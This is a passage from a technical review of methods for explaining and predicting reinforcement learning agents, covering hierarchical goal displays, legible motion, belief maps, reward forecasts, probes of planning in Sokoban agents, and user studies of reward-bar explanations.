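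Knowing the waypoint at (0, 2) leaves fewer possible paths than knowing the right target, but it doesn't determine which target the agent reaches first. Someone standing at (−3, 2) would rather know the target, even though that leaves ten possible routes. Path entropy counts every difference between routes equally, so a goal can score better even if it omits what this person most needs to know. A better measure for them is the entropy of the first target, which is 1 bit if they know the waypoint and 0 if they know the target.

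A nearby goal fixes the agent's next few steps but not what it does afterwards. When the goal is farther away, it fixes where the agent will end up, but the number of shortest routes there grows quickly with distance. On a grid, a goal one step east and one step north has 2 shortest routes, one five steps in each direction has 252, and one ten steps in each direction has 184,756.

*A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps each goal until it decides the goal is finished. Murphy warns that without some constraint on how long goals last, the agent may reach one of two extremes, learning goals that last a single step or a goal that never ends. A one-step goal only restates the next action, and a goal that never ends gives an observer no intermediate target to follow. Murphy suggests remedies such as a minimum duration or a penalty for choosing a new goal.

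The navigation study by Rietz and colleagues is closer to the one-step extreme, because each goal covers at most ten steps, or 2.5 m. If the targets lie 4 m to either side of the centre, the whole trip takes about 45 steps, so the agent needs at least five goals. The observer sees only one goal at a time.

Within those 2.5 m, knowing the goal leaves little uncertainty that matters about the agent's route. Suppose the goal is 1.25 m east and 1.25 m north of the agent, far from the obstacle. The agent can come within the required 0.4 m in eight steps, by any of 70 shortest routes. However, its navigation penalty depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, so it does best by staying close to the diagonal. Sixteen routes tie for best, which leaves 4 bits of uncertainty. At any moment, the agent's possible positions on these routes are at most about 35 cm apart, so few observers would care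 which route it took.

An observer could learn both the destination and the next steps if the agent displayed a distant goal and a nearby one together. On the grid, only one path is possible once both (0, 2) and (3, 2) are known. The agent of Rietz and colleagues can't display two goals at once, because its meta-controller doesn't choose the next goal until the current run has ended.

### Two designs for robot arms

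Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019), in *Dot-to-Dot*, trained simulated robots to move a cube to a given position or orientation. Each sub-goal is a position or orientation for the cube to reach on the way, and the last is always the task's end goal. The display marks this end goal from the start, so an observer knows the destination throughout and also sees the next sub-goal.

The three tasks used to test the design were pushing a cube across a table with a Fetch robot arm, lifting a cube to a point in the air with the same arm, and turning a cube in the fingers of a Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 separate joint commands. With the arm, the sub-goal appeared about halfway between the cube and its destination. In the pushing task, it also lay on the tabletop, although nothing in the design prevented the higher-level controller from placing it inside the table or in mid-air. With explicit sub-goals,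 the agent learned to push slightly more slowly and to lift slightly faster than with a standard method without a hierarchy.

Beyret and colleagues also drew a heat map of the value the higher-level controller assigned to each possible sub-goal on the table. After one round of training, the values were almost the same everywhere. By the end, there was a clear region of high values midway between the cube and its destination. The agent uses only the highest point, but the map also shows whether other sub-goals would have been nearly as good, which a single displayed goal does not. Beyret and colleagues used still frames and heat maps to judge whether the sub-goals made sense, and did not ask other people to predict the robot's movements.

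The robot arm that Lu and colleagues trained has no separate goal to display, because each of its actions specifies a target. It has 51,200 actions, one for every pixel of a 320 by 160 image. Lu and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated flying agent that had to land on a flat, non-grey surface. It chose a correct spot 90% of the time, as did an agent that learned only the total reward.

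Lu and colleagues write that ambiguity does not affect their explanations, because every action comes with a clear goal. The goal does identify the next operation, but one of their examples shows a problem with the reasons given for choosing it. The robot chooses between two points, each on a blue cube, with total values of 1.073 and 1.003. The RDX for the chosen point shows an advantage of 0.09 in shape and a disadvantage of 0.02 in colour. Neither cube has a better shape or colour, so these differences probably come from errors in the learned values or from different chances of a failed grasp. A reader who took the RDX literally would conclude that the robot chose the point for its cube's shape.

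Most other hierarchical designs had different aims. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies that are relevant to explanation, of which 12 were meant to make the agent interpretable. Some of these attach words or symbols to the agent's sub-policies. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that not all such algorithms produce behaviour people can interpret.

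### How a stated goal can fail

A hierarchy doesn't remove ties between plans. On the grid, the higher-level controller has to choose between two equally good targets, just as the flat agent had to choose between equally good first steps. The displayed goal shows which target it chose, but nothing in the task favors that target over the other. If a designer gave the higher-level controller its own component values, they could be ambiguous for the same reason as the flat agent's.

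*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), a survey published before the work of Rietz and colleagues, called for explanations of why an agent selected a goal and how that goal affected its actions. The survey found no attempts to use the agent's current goal as context for an explanation.

An observer also doesn't know which goal will come next. Murphy shows that this affects the values as well as the display. If an agent's values stop at the end of the current goal, two actions that both complete it for the same reward look equally good, even if one leaves the agent trapped and the other leaves it close to many valuable goals. His alternative counts what happens afterwards:

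$$W_g(z) = \max_{a,d}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma (1-d)\, W_g(z') + \gamma\, d\, \max_{g'} W_{g'}(z') \right]$$

Here $z$ is the agent's internal state, $g$ is its goal, and $r$ is the reward, which includes a penalty for declaring a goal finished too early. The variable $d$ is 1 if the agent declares the goal finished and 0 otherwise. The last term is the value of the best next goal.

This would extend the navigation agent's obstacle bars beyond the current goal but bring back the original ambiguity. If two next goals have the same total value but different obstacle penalties, the last term doesn't determine which penalty belongs in the bar.

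Even a correctly displayed goal is a poor prediction if the agent doesn't reach it. In one of Beyret and colleagues' examples, the robot hand ran out of time before it had turned the cube to the first sub-goal. The higher-level controller then moved on to the end goal, which the hand reached. The sub-goal had helped bring the cube closer to its final orientation, but an observer who expected the cube to pass through the displayed orientation would have been wrong. The researchers suggest that future agents could use sub-goals they need not reach, which would only indicate a direction.

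One remedy is to display the chance of success as well. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) proposes this probability as a basis for explaining hierarchical agents and extends a method that estimates it from the agent's stored experience. If an agent reaches a goal 95% of the time, the uncertainty about whether it will arrive is 0.29 bits. At 60%, it is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The probability still doesn't show where the agent will be if it fails.

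Some agents abandon their goals partway. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studies an agent that cooks with a human partner in the video game Overcooked. Its higher level chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and chooses again at every time step. Pilot users found a running display of these choices excessive and confusing, so the researchers announced a subtask only when it mattered for coordination, such as when the human was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between announcements.

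The agent could change its subtask during those six seconds, and Fernandes and Sardinha report that its actions sometimes didn't match its stated intentions. In their experiment with 38 people, the announcements did not significantly improve the score. Making the agent finish each goal before starting another, as in Murphy's design, would avoid the mismatches. But an agent that can't switch goals may cooperate badly with a partner who has just picked up the onion it was going for.

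People may also be unable to read the goal. Rietz and colleagues used coordinates, which anyone can mark on a map, but many agents learn their own way of representing goals. In the general scheme that *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes, a function $\phi$ condenses each state into a short list of numbers. The higher level chooses such a list as the sub-goal $g_t$, and the lower level earns more reward the closer it gets:

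$$r_{\text{int}} = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert^2$$

If $\phi$ is a learned function, the displayed goal might be sixteen numbers with no obvious meaning. A developer could search for states whose condensed form is close to $g_t$ and show pictures of them. But because $\phi$ discards information, very different states can have almost the same form. If the left and right targets did, the developer couldn't tell from the pictures where the agent was going.

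Murphy adds that an agent that learns its own goals may end up with duplicates, or with goals it can never reach. If two goals are duplicates, an observer could mistake a switch from one label to the other for a change of plan, even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

### Why these goals don't explain a flat agent

A flat agent has no goal to display, and its developers can't substitute the goal of a hierarchical agent trained on the same task. On the grid, both agents could be optimal and still visit the targets in opposite orders. If each agent chose its order by an independent coin toss, the displayed target would be wrong half the time.

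The hierarchical agent may not be optimal for the original task either. Klissarov and colleagues note that single actions can always represent an optimal policy, whereas a fixed set of longer behaviours may exclude it. If the designer of the grid agent required every trip to start with a waypoint at (0, 3), one row too far north, the best trip would take 13 steps instead of 11. The display would describe this agent correctly, but a flat agent would have no reason to go to (0, 3). Klissarov and colleagues describe the usual trade-off as losing some performance to learn from less data. A designer who wants readable goals may have to accept a similar loss.

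*What Did You Think Would Happen?* proves that a flat agent's Q-values are not always enough to determine what it is heading for. Someone observing the agent after training may therefore have to infer its goal from its movements.

### Reading a goal from movement

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties of motion. A motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

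The conflict arises when a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side. People expect it to take the direct path to the right-hand object, but the first part of that path may look much like the path to the other object. A path that first swings out further to the right makes the goal clear sooner (Robohub, *planning robot motions that humans can relate to*). *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. In tests with novice users, exaggerating the motion within the limit made the goal significantly easier to infer, but going beyond it made the motion confusing and left people feeling significantly less sure of the robot's intent.

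On the grid, an observer who assumes that the agent is optimal can quickly infer which target it will visit first. A first step east means the right target, while a first step north leaves both possible. Of the ten paths that go right first, six reveal the target after one step, three after two steps and one after three. Displaying the target therefore saves the observer an average of 1.5 steps of watching on these paths. The benefit is small if waiting is safe, but it can be decisive if someone has to stop the agent before it moves.

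When several paths are tied, an agent can make its goal legible without losing any reward. The grid agent could always take its sideways steps before its steps north, so that its first move reveals the target. A developer who can change the tie-breaking rule could do this with an existing flat agent, without retraining it. The method fails if the observer can't rely on the agent being optimal, because a poor agent might step east and then go west.

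### Known goals in unfamiliar situations

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer can infer under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, that it has learned exactly what its actions do in one environment, and that the observer has complete data from that environment, including how well each outcome serves the agent's goal. They call the agent *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

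A tie prevents strong predictability even when the environment has not changed. On the grid, an observer can rule out a first step south, but not a step north, east or west. Once the observer knows that the agent will go to the right-hand target first, they can rule out west as well.

Bellot and colleagues show that a change in the environment can make prediction fail even when no two actions are tied for best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It is then used for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. In one model, treatment A would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment B in 20%. In the other, A would succeed in 40% and B in 80%. An observer who knows that the AI's goal is to cure as many patients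 as possible still can't tell which treatment it will choose without knowing which model it has learned.

The data narrow the possibilities. Across all models that fit, A's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than B's to 80 points higher. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, the data don't narrow the possibilities at all, and the observer can't rule out any action.

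The range also widens if the observer is slightly wrong about the goal. Suppose the system has learned its own measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded measure does. A could then be anywhere from 64 points worse to 82 points better by the system's measure. If the relation between the two measures is unknown, the range is from 100 points worse to 100 points better.

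An observer doesn't have to infer a hierarchical agent's current goal, because the displayed goal is the input that the agent's lower level acts on. But the observer still doesn't know what the lower level has learned about the world. If someone moved the obstacle in the arena to a place it had never been during training, the display would still show the right destination, but past runs might be a poor guide to the route. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments can give a narrower range than data from one. Developers could therefore make such an agent easier to predict by testing it with the obstacle in many places.

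## Other ways to show what the agent expects to happen

A flat agent has no goal to display, but it can learn to predict its own future alongside its Q-values. Existing methods predict the states an agent will visit, the rewards it will collect or the events it will cause, without needing a second controller.

### Belief maps

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* proposes that an agent record where it expects to go while it learns, because its Q-values alone may not reveal this later. The record is a *belief map*, written $H(s,a)$. It is a table of occupancies, the expected discounted visits to every state and action after the agent takes $a$ in $s$. When the agent arrives in the next state $s'$, it finds the action $a^+$ with the highest Q-value there and updates the whole table:

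$$H(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^{+})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with 1 in the entry for the current state and action and 0 elsewhere. The rule is Q-learning with a visit in place of the reward. It counts the current visit and adds the discounted visits expected from the next state onward.

A belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value, for every state and action. Theorem 2 states that the two stay consistent throughout learning in a table if both start at zero. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are zero. Suppose they agree before some update. Multiplying the map's update by the rewards then gives

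$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a^{+})\right],$$

which is exactly the new Q-value, so they also agree afterwards. The argument requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, and both updates to use the same learning rate and the same $a^+$.

The theorem guarantees that the map agrees with the Q-value, but not that either is accurate. Suppose a move ends the trip and gives a reward of −7, and the learning rate is 0.5. After one update, the Q-value is −3.5 and the map holds half a visit. Both are wrong, since the correct values are −7 and one visit, but they agree because half a visit times −7 is −3.5. Agreement is also weak evidence of where the agent is going. For the delivery vehicle at the fork, a map of the far left road and a map of the far right road both give −7 when multiplied by the rewards.

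In a table that starts with random numbers, the map and the Q-values differ at first but eventually converge. Yau, Russell and Hadfield note that the guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because random initial weights break the first step of the induction. The second step may also fail. The Q-values and the map come from separate networks, and each update changes a network's output for many other states, so the two could diverge even if they started equal.

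Ties affect belief maps in the same way as component values. If the vehicle rotates through its three roads during training, its map will show a third of a visit to each, although the vehicle takes only one of them afterwards. Freezing the policy before learning the map fixes this problem too.

The paper tests belief maps on three standard tasks. In blackjack, when the agent had a total of 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for drawing a card showed that it expected to keep drawing until it had a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards are worth ten. A second agent, trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games, stopped drawing too early. Its map showed that it did so because it expected to exceed 21 more often than the well-trained agent did. A simulation would have used the real odds, so it would not have shown this mistaken expectation. This example is the paper's best answer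 to the referee who asked why a developer shouldn't just run the policy forward.

The second task was cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers divided its continuous measurements into 162 cells. The belief map included states that a simulated run never visited. The researchers attribute this to the coarse cells: a simulation from one exact starting point always gives the same run, but the agent observes only which cell it is in, and small differences within a cell lead to different futures.

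In the third task, a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. The maps for the best and second-best actions in one state showed two different routes that were equally good. The Q-values would have shown only that the two actions tied.

However, the maps are large. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so it needs 3,000 Q-values, but full belief maps for all of them take 9 million numbers in total. Yau, Russell and Hadfield acknowledge that the method works best on small tasks. They suggest counting visits to a few concepts that people use instead, such as chess positions where a piece is pinned.

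### Forecasting each reward separately

A belief map adds up visits over time, so early in a trip the taxi's outward and return journeys overlap on the map. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time instead. Its *temporal reward decomposition* predicts each of the next $N$ rewards separately and combines all later rewards into one final number.

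In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The discounted rewards behind them are:

| Action | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

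Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, and the drone moves down only because it would reach the coins sooner than the chest. Reward decomposition would show the user that one route has coins and the other a chest, but not that their values differ because of timing.

Let $q_i(s,a)$ be the predicted discounted reward $i$ steps later, and $q_N(s,a)$ the sum of all rewards from step $N$ on. After a transition with reward $r$, the agent finds the next action $a^+$ with the highest summed forecast and trains each prediction toward a target $y_i$:

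$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^{+}) \;\text{ for } 0<i<N, \qquad y_N = \gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a^{+}) + q_N(s',a^{+})\right]$$

A reward five steps away from the current state is four steps away from the next one, so the rule shifts the next state's forecast one place later. The targets add up to the usual Q-learning target. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum, but the separate predictions did not converge to the right rewards, which is expected because many sequences have the same sum.

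To test how the new output affects scores and training speed, they retrained existing agents for three Atari games with it. One set of retrained agents, which predicted 25 separate rewards, scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man. The original agents had scored 387, 1,324 and 2,433. These results show that the forecast does little harm, but they don't show that it helps, because the retrained agents had 4 million more steps of training. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because retraining also required querying the original agent.

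The Space Invaders agent, which made 40 separate predictions, expected a reward every eight or nine steps. Its forecasts of the first two rewards were sharp, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its forecast of the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In the submarine game Seaquest, the forecasts for firing and for waiting differed by one early reward and one slightly later one, then converged, evidently because the agent expected to fire soon anyway.

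These forecasts show when rewards will arrive but not where the agent will be. The corridor robot earns its only reward when it completes the second visit, and the two visits take the same number of moves in either order. Its forecast is therefore identical whether it goes north or south first.

### Forecasting events and reward components

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user choose what to forecast. Given an outcome $o$, such as a reward or an event, the method estimates its expected value $h$ steps after action $a$ under a fixed policy $\pi$:

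$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, this expected value is the probability of the event at that step.

The method first learns a separate value for each horizon. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of the outcome over the next $h$ steps, with $Q_0 = 0$. After each transition, with $a'$ the action that $\pi$ picks in $s'$, the update is

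$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a) + \alpha\left[o + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Subtracting neighbouring horizons then isolates a single step:

$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^{h}}$$

Suppose the corridor robot is about to step east and is certain to reach the northern place on its third move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two-step value is 0 and the three-step value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Dividing the difference by 0.81 gives a probability of 1 that the robot arrives on its third move.

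Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the values converge when stored in a table, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates meet the usual conditions. They don't learn $O_h$ directly because, they say, that would require data from the policy they want to explain, which may never try the rejected actions. That seems too pessimistic, because the shifted update of Towers and colleagues learns each step's reward directly from single recorded transitions, whichever policy produced them.

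Their method is useful when actions tie because it learns the forecasts for a finished policy, so they reflect how that policy breaks ties. They don't mix in paths that the agent took only during training.

A forecast with a horizon of $H$ steps leaves out everything later. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the missing part of the value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 40 steps, this limit is about 67 out of a possible 100, so most of the value could lie beyond the forecast. A horizon of 459 steps brings the limit down to 1. Temporal reward decomposition includes the remaining rewards in its final number but does not show when they arrive.

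The method can also forecast each reward component separately at every step. In the arena of Rietz and colleagues, this could settle whether the flat agent at the centre was going right or left first, because a forecast with a long enough horizon would show whether most of its obstacle penalties start after about 32 steps or almost at once.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a taxi that has limited fuel and gets held up by traffic on one move in ten. The forecasts showed different plans for two starting states that differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. An observer could thus find the fuel level at which the plan changes, a threshold nobody had programmed in.

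The researchers also calculated the exact probabilities and compared them with the learned forecasts over 10,000 episodes. The typical (root-mean-square) error was between about 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points across the six events. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, but some errors were large. The worst error for each event ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points for actions the policy chose, and from 21 to 78 for actions it rejected. A contrastive explanation needs both forecasts, and an observer looking at a single state can't tell whether the error there is large.

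### A coin toss at the junction

Each method can be compared with a stated goal in the corridor, just before the robot steps east. In one version of the task, the robot tosses a coin at the junction to decide which place to visit first, and in the other it always goes north first.

| Display | Coin toss | Always north first |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Half the first visits north, half south | First visit north |
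| Temporal reward decomposition | 10 points on the seventh move | 10 points on the seventh move |
| Temporal policy decomposition of the event "reaches the northern place" | 50% on the third move, 50% on the seventh | 100% on the third move |
| Goal chosen before setting off | North or south, as the toss fell | North |

If the agent tosses a coin at the junction, a forecast of half and half is correct, and no method could do better, because the side isn't decided yet. A hierarchical agent can show the side in advance only because its higher-level controller tosses the coin earlier and stores the result. If that controller also waited until the junction, its display would be no more informative than the half-and-half forecast. A flat agent could also toss its coin before setting off and store the result as part of its state, and forecasts for that state would show the side too.

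An early choice helps someone standing in the northern arm because it removes the 1 bit of uncertainty while they still have time to move. The robot loses no reward by deciding early, since the two orders are equally good and nothing it could learn on the way would change that. In a task where the robot might learn something new on the way, such as that a corridor is blocked, committing early could reduce its reward.

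If a fixed rule breaks the tie, the belief map and the event forecast show which side the agent will take, without redesigning the agent. This covers many trained agents, because they no longer explore and always take the same one of several tied actions. But a forecast learned while the greedy action was still switching could give the two sides equal probability, even for a robot that now always goes north. An observer couldn't tell this forecast from one for a robot that chooses between the sides at random.

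A forecast can also cover what happens after the agent reaches its first target, whereas a goal display goes blank or changes at that point. But an observer can read a single goal at a glance, while a forecast may contain hundreds of numbers, and someone has to choose which to show. Researchers have tested with users *what people can do with a forecast of rewards*.

### Reading a plan from internal activity

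Some agents already compute a plan as part of choosing an action. Much of the research on reading such plans uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a separate network to predict a Sokoban agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that tries out moves in a learned model of the game, accuracy was 40% when the predictor saw only the current position and action, and 87% when it also saw MuZero's most explored sequence of moves. For two agents without such an explicit plan, accuracy improved only moderately when the predictor saw their internal activity.

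Simulation worked better for those two agents. When Chung and colleagues ran each agent forward in an accurate learned model of the game, the resulting predictions were more accurate than even those based on explicit plans. With deliberately poor models, simulation generally lost more accuracy in predicting actions than explicit plans did. A developer with a good simulator may therefore be able to predict a flat agent without a hierarchy or a learned forecast.

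One of the two agents was a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a flat agent whose network keeps an internal grid matching the puzzle's squares and updates it several times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in this grid. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, that used the activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it did either before the episode ended. These probes far outperformed probes given only the puzzle, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave its network time to improve the plan.

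A probe might read information that the agent never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as never used and point toward the long one. When they made this change in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

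In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes weren't necessary. In their DRC agent, individual parts of the grid, which they call path channels, each stood for movement in one direction. Some predicted moves well up to 10 steps ahead, and others beyond 10 steps, until the end of the episode. Erasing the stored activity of these channels at each step cut the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the remaining channels.

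Taufeeque and colleagues also observed how the network breaks a tie. In one puzzle, the agent could push a box down and then right, or right and then down, and the two paths were equally good. At first, both were active in the network with similar strength. Channels for different directions inhibit each other, and within about two moves the slightly stronger path had suppressed the other. The inhibition has a fixed bias that favours down over right. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. The network therefore broke the tie by a learned rule, and an observer could read the result from its activity only after it had settled on one path.

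The newest of these studies, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the plan is least complete at the start, when an observer who might need to intervene would most want to see it. The study applied similar probes to agents with two and four layers, both of which solved over 98% of test puzzles. It set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted directions were correct. At first, the two-layer agent's plan covered less of its future route than the four-layer agent's did, but it caught up over the next few steps. At 93% accuracy, if mistakes were independent, five predicted directions in a row would all be right only about 70% of the time.

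In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole puzzle. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that see only a small window of a 96 by 96 cell arena, where they search for food and water and avoid predators. A linear decoder could use the activity of a network with 512 units to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50–100 steps ahead. The researchers interpret this as evidence of planning. But beating chance is a much lower standard than predicting the correct route, and position can be partly predictable without a plan. For example, an agent near the edge of the arena can only go along it or back inward.

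The result also depended on how Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the agents. They trained the network to output the agent's current position as well as to maximise reward. When they removed this extra task, the decoder no longer did better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas.

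## What people can predict from these explanations

The probes in the Sokoban studies learned from many labelled examples how to decode an agent's plan. A person usually gets only a chart and a few minutes to study it, so a display may not help them even if it contains enough information to predict the agent. Several studies have tested reward-based explanations on people, but they gave participants different tasks, and the results depend heavily on the task.

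### Guessing a tank's next target

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game, controlling a tank that must attack one of the four friendly or enemy objects around it. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. When it destroys an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

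A control group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's values. A third saw reward bars instead, and a fourth saw both. The 24 bars showed six component values for each of the four possible attacks.

At each of 14 decisions, participants guessed the target and gave their reasons before seeing what the agent did and their group's explanation. The study therefore tested whether explanations of past decisions help people predict new ones. With the display that Rietz and colleagues proposed, an observer would make predictions while looking at the bars, and the study didn't test this.

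After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave up to 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent attacks enemies rather than friends, and adjusted scores slightly for finer points and errors. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points between these groups, almost the value of one basic idea, and a standard deviation of about 31 points within each group. The groups that saw only one explanation did not score significantly higher than the control group.

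Some of the gain may come from the tutorial, which introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. One of the four ideas is that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this idea had seen the bars.

Predictions varied much more. A longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyses them by situation:

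| Decisions | Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy to guess | At least 75% of the control group were right |
| 3, 4, 7 | An enemy tank is on the map | Both groups with reward bars beat both groups without |
| 6, 9, 11 | Several plausible targets | The control group did best, and the group with both explanations did worst |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacks neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than guessing (25%) |

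The decisions with enemy tanks are the best evidence that reward bars can help people predict what the agent will do. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, but many people expected it to protect a friendly city from the tank. At decision 4, 77% of participants guessed wrong. There were bars for forts, towns and cities but none for tanks, so people who had seen the bars had some evidence that tanks mattered little to the agent.

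At decision 10, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. The agent's own health was probably the key factor, and reward bars don't show which features of a situation affect the agent's values.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent. The two groups that saw bars had the highest accuracy at a combined total of five decisions, the same number as the group that saw only saliency maps. Many people who had seen the bars tried to guess the agent's action by imagining its next bars. Those who saw only bars referred to the current map less often than the other groups did.

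People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Penalties the agent would never incur

The tank agent learned its component values with drSARSA, which includes the consequences of random exploration. Because the agent sometimes attacked its friends at random during training, its bars showed large predicted penalties for harming friends, often even when it was about to attack an enemy. After training, however, it appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option.

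Anderson and colleagues call this error "paranoia". Only eight participants described it, and all eight had seen reward bars. This supports using the bars for debugging, because the error was in the agent's values and was hard to notice from its behaviour alone. But about 60 people saw the bars, so most of them missed the error or didn't think it worth mentioning.

Noticing the penalties is easier than working out where they come from. One participant wrote that the agent seemed afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. The bars fit that reading, but someone who doesn't know the learning rule can't tell whether the penalties reflect a real risk or are left over from training.

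The participant who gave the highest-scoring description in the study took the penalties literally, saying that the agent attacked the largest and healthiest bases so that it would take damage and die before it could harm its allies. This may be partly right, because the agent chooses its target by adding up the component values, and an exaggerated penalty can affect that choice. A reward bar can therefore correctly explain an action even when, as here, it poorly predicts what the agent will do later.

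### Identifying priorities on a highway and in Ms. Pac-Man

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with a *policy summary*, a small selection of scenes from the agent's runs. They chose the scenes with HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir that looks for states where the choice of action matters most. For a simulated highway, they measured the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

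$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Ms. Pac-Man, where several actions are redundant, importance is instead the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, so any tie for best has an importance of zero. At the junction in the corridor, north and south are both worth 5.90 and west is worth 4.78, so the highway formula gives 1.12 and the Ms. Pac-Man formula gives 0. A summary made with the Ms. Pac-Man formula would leave out the robot's turn at the junction, unless the turn came just before or after a more important moment.

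Participants saw scenes from the agent's runs, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random and shown with or without reward bars. The scenes were still images if they had bars and short videos if they didn't. After screening, 127 people judged four highway agents and 159 judged three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents had learned from differently weighted rewards. One highway agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it prioritised neither.

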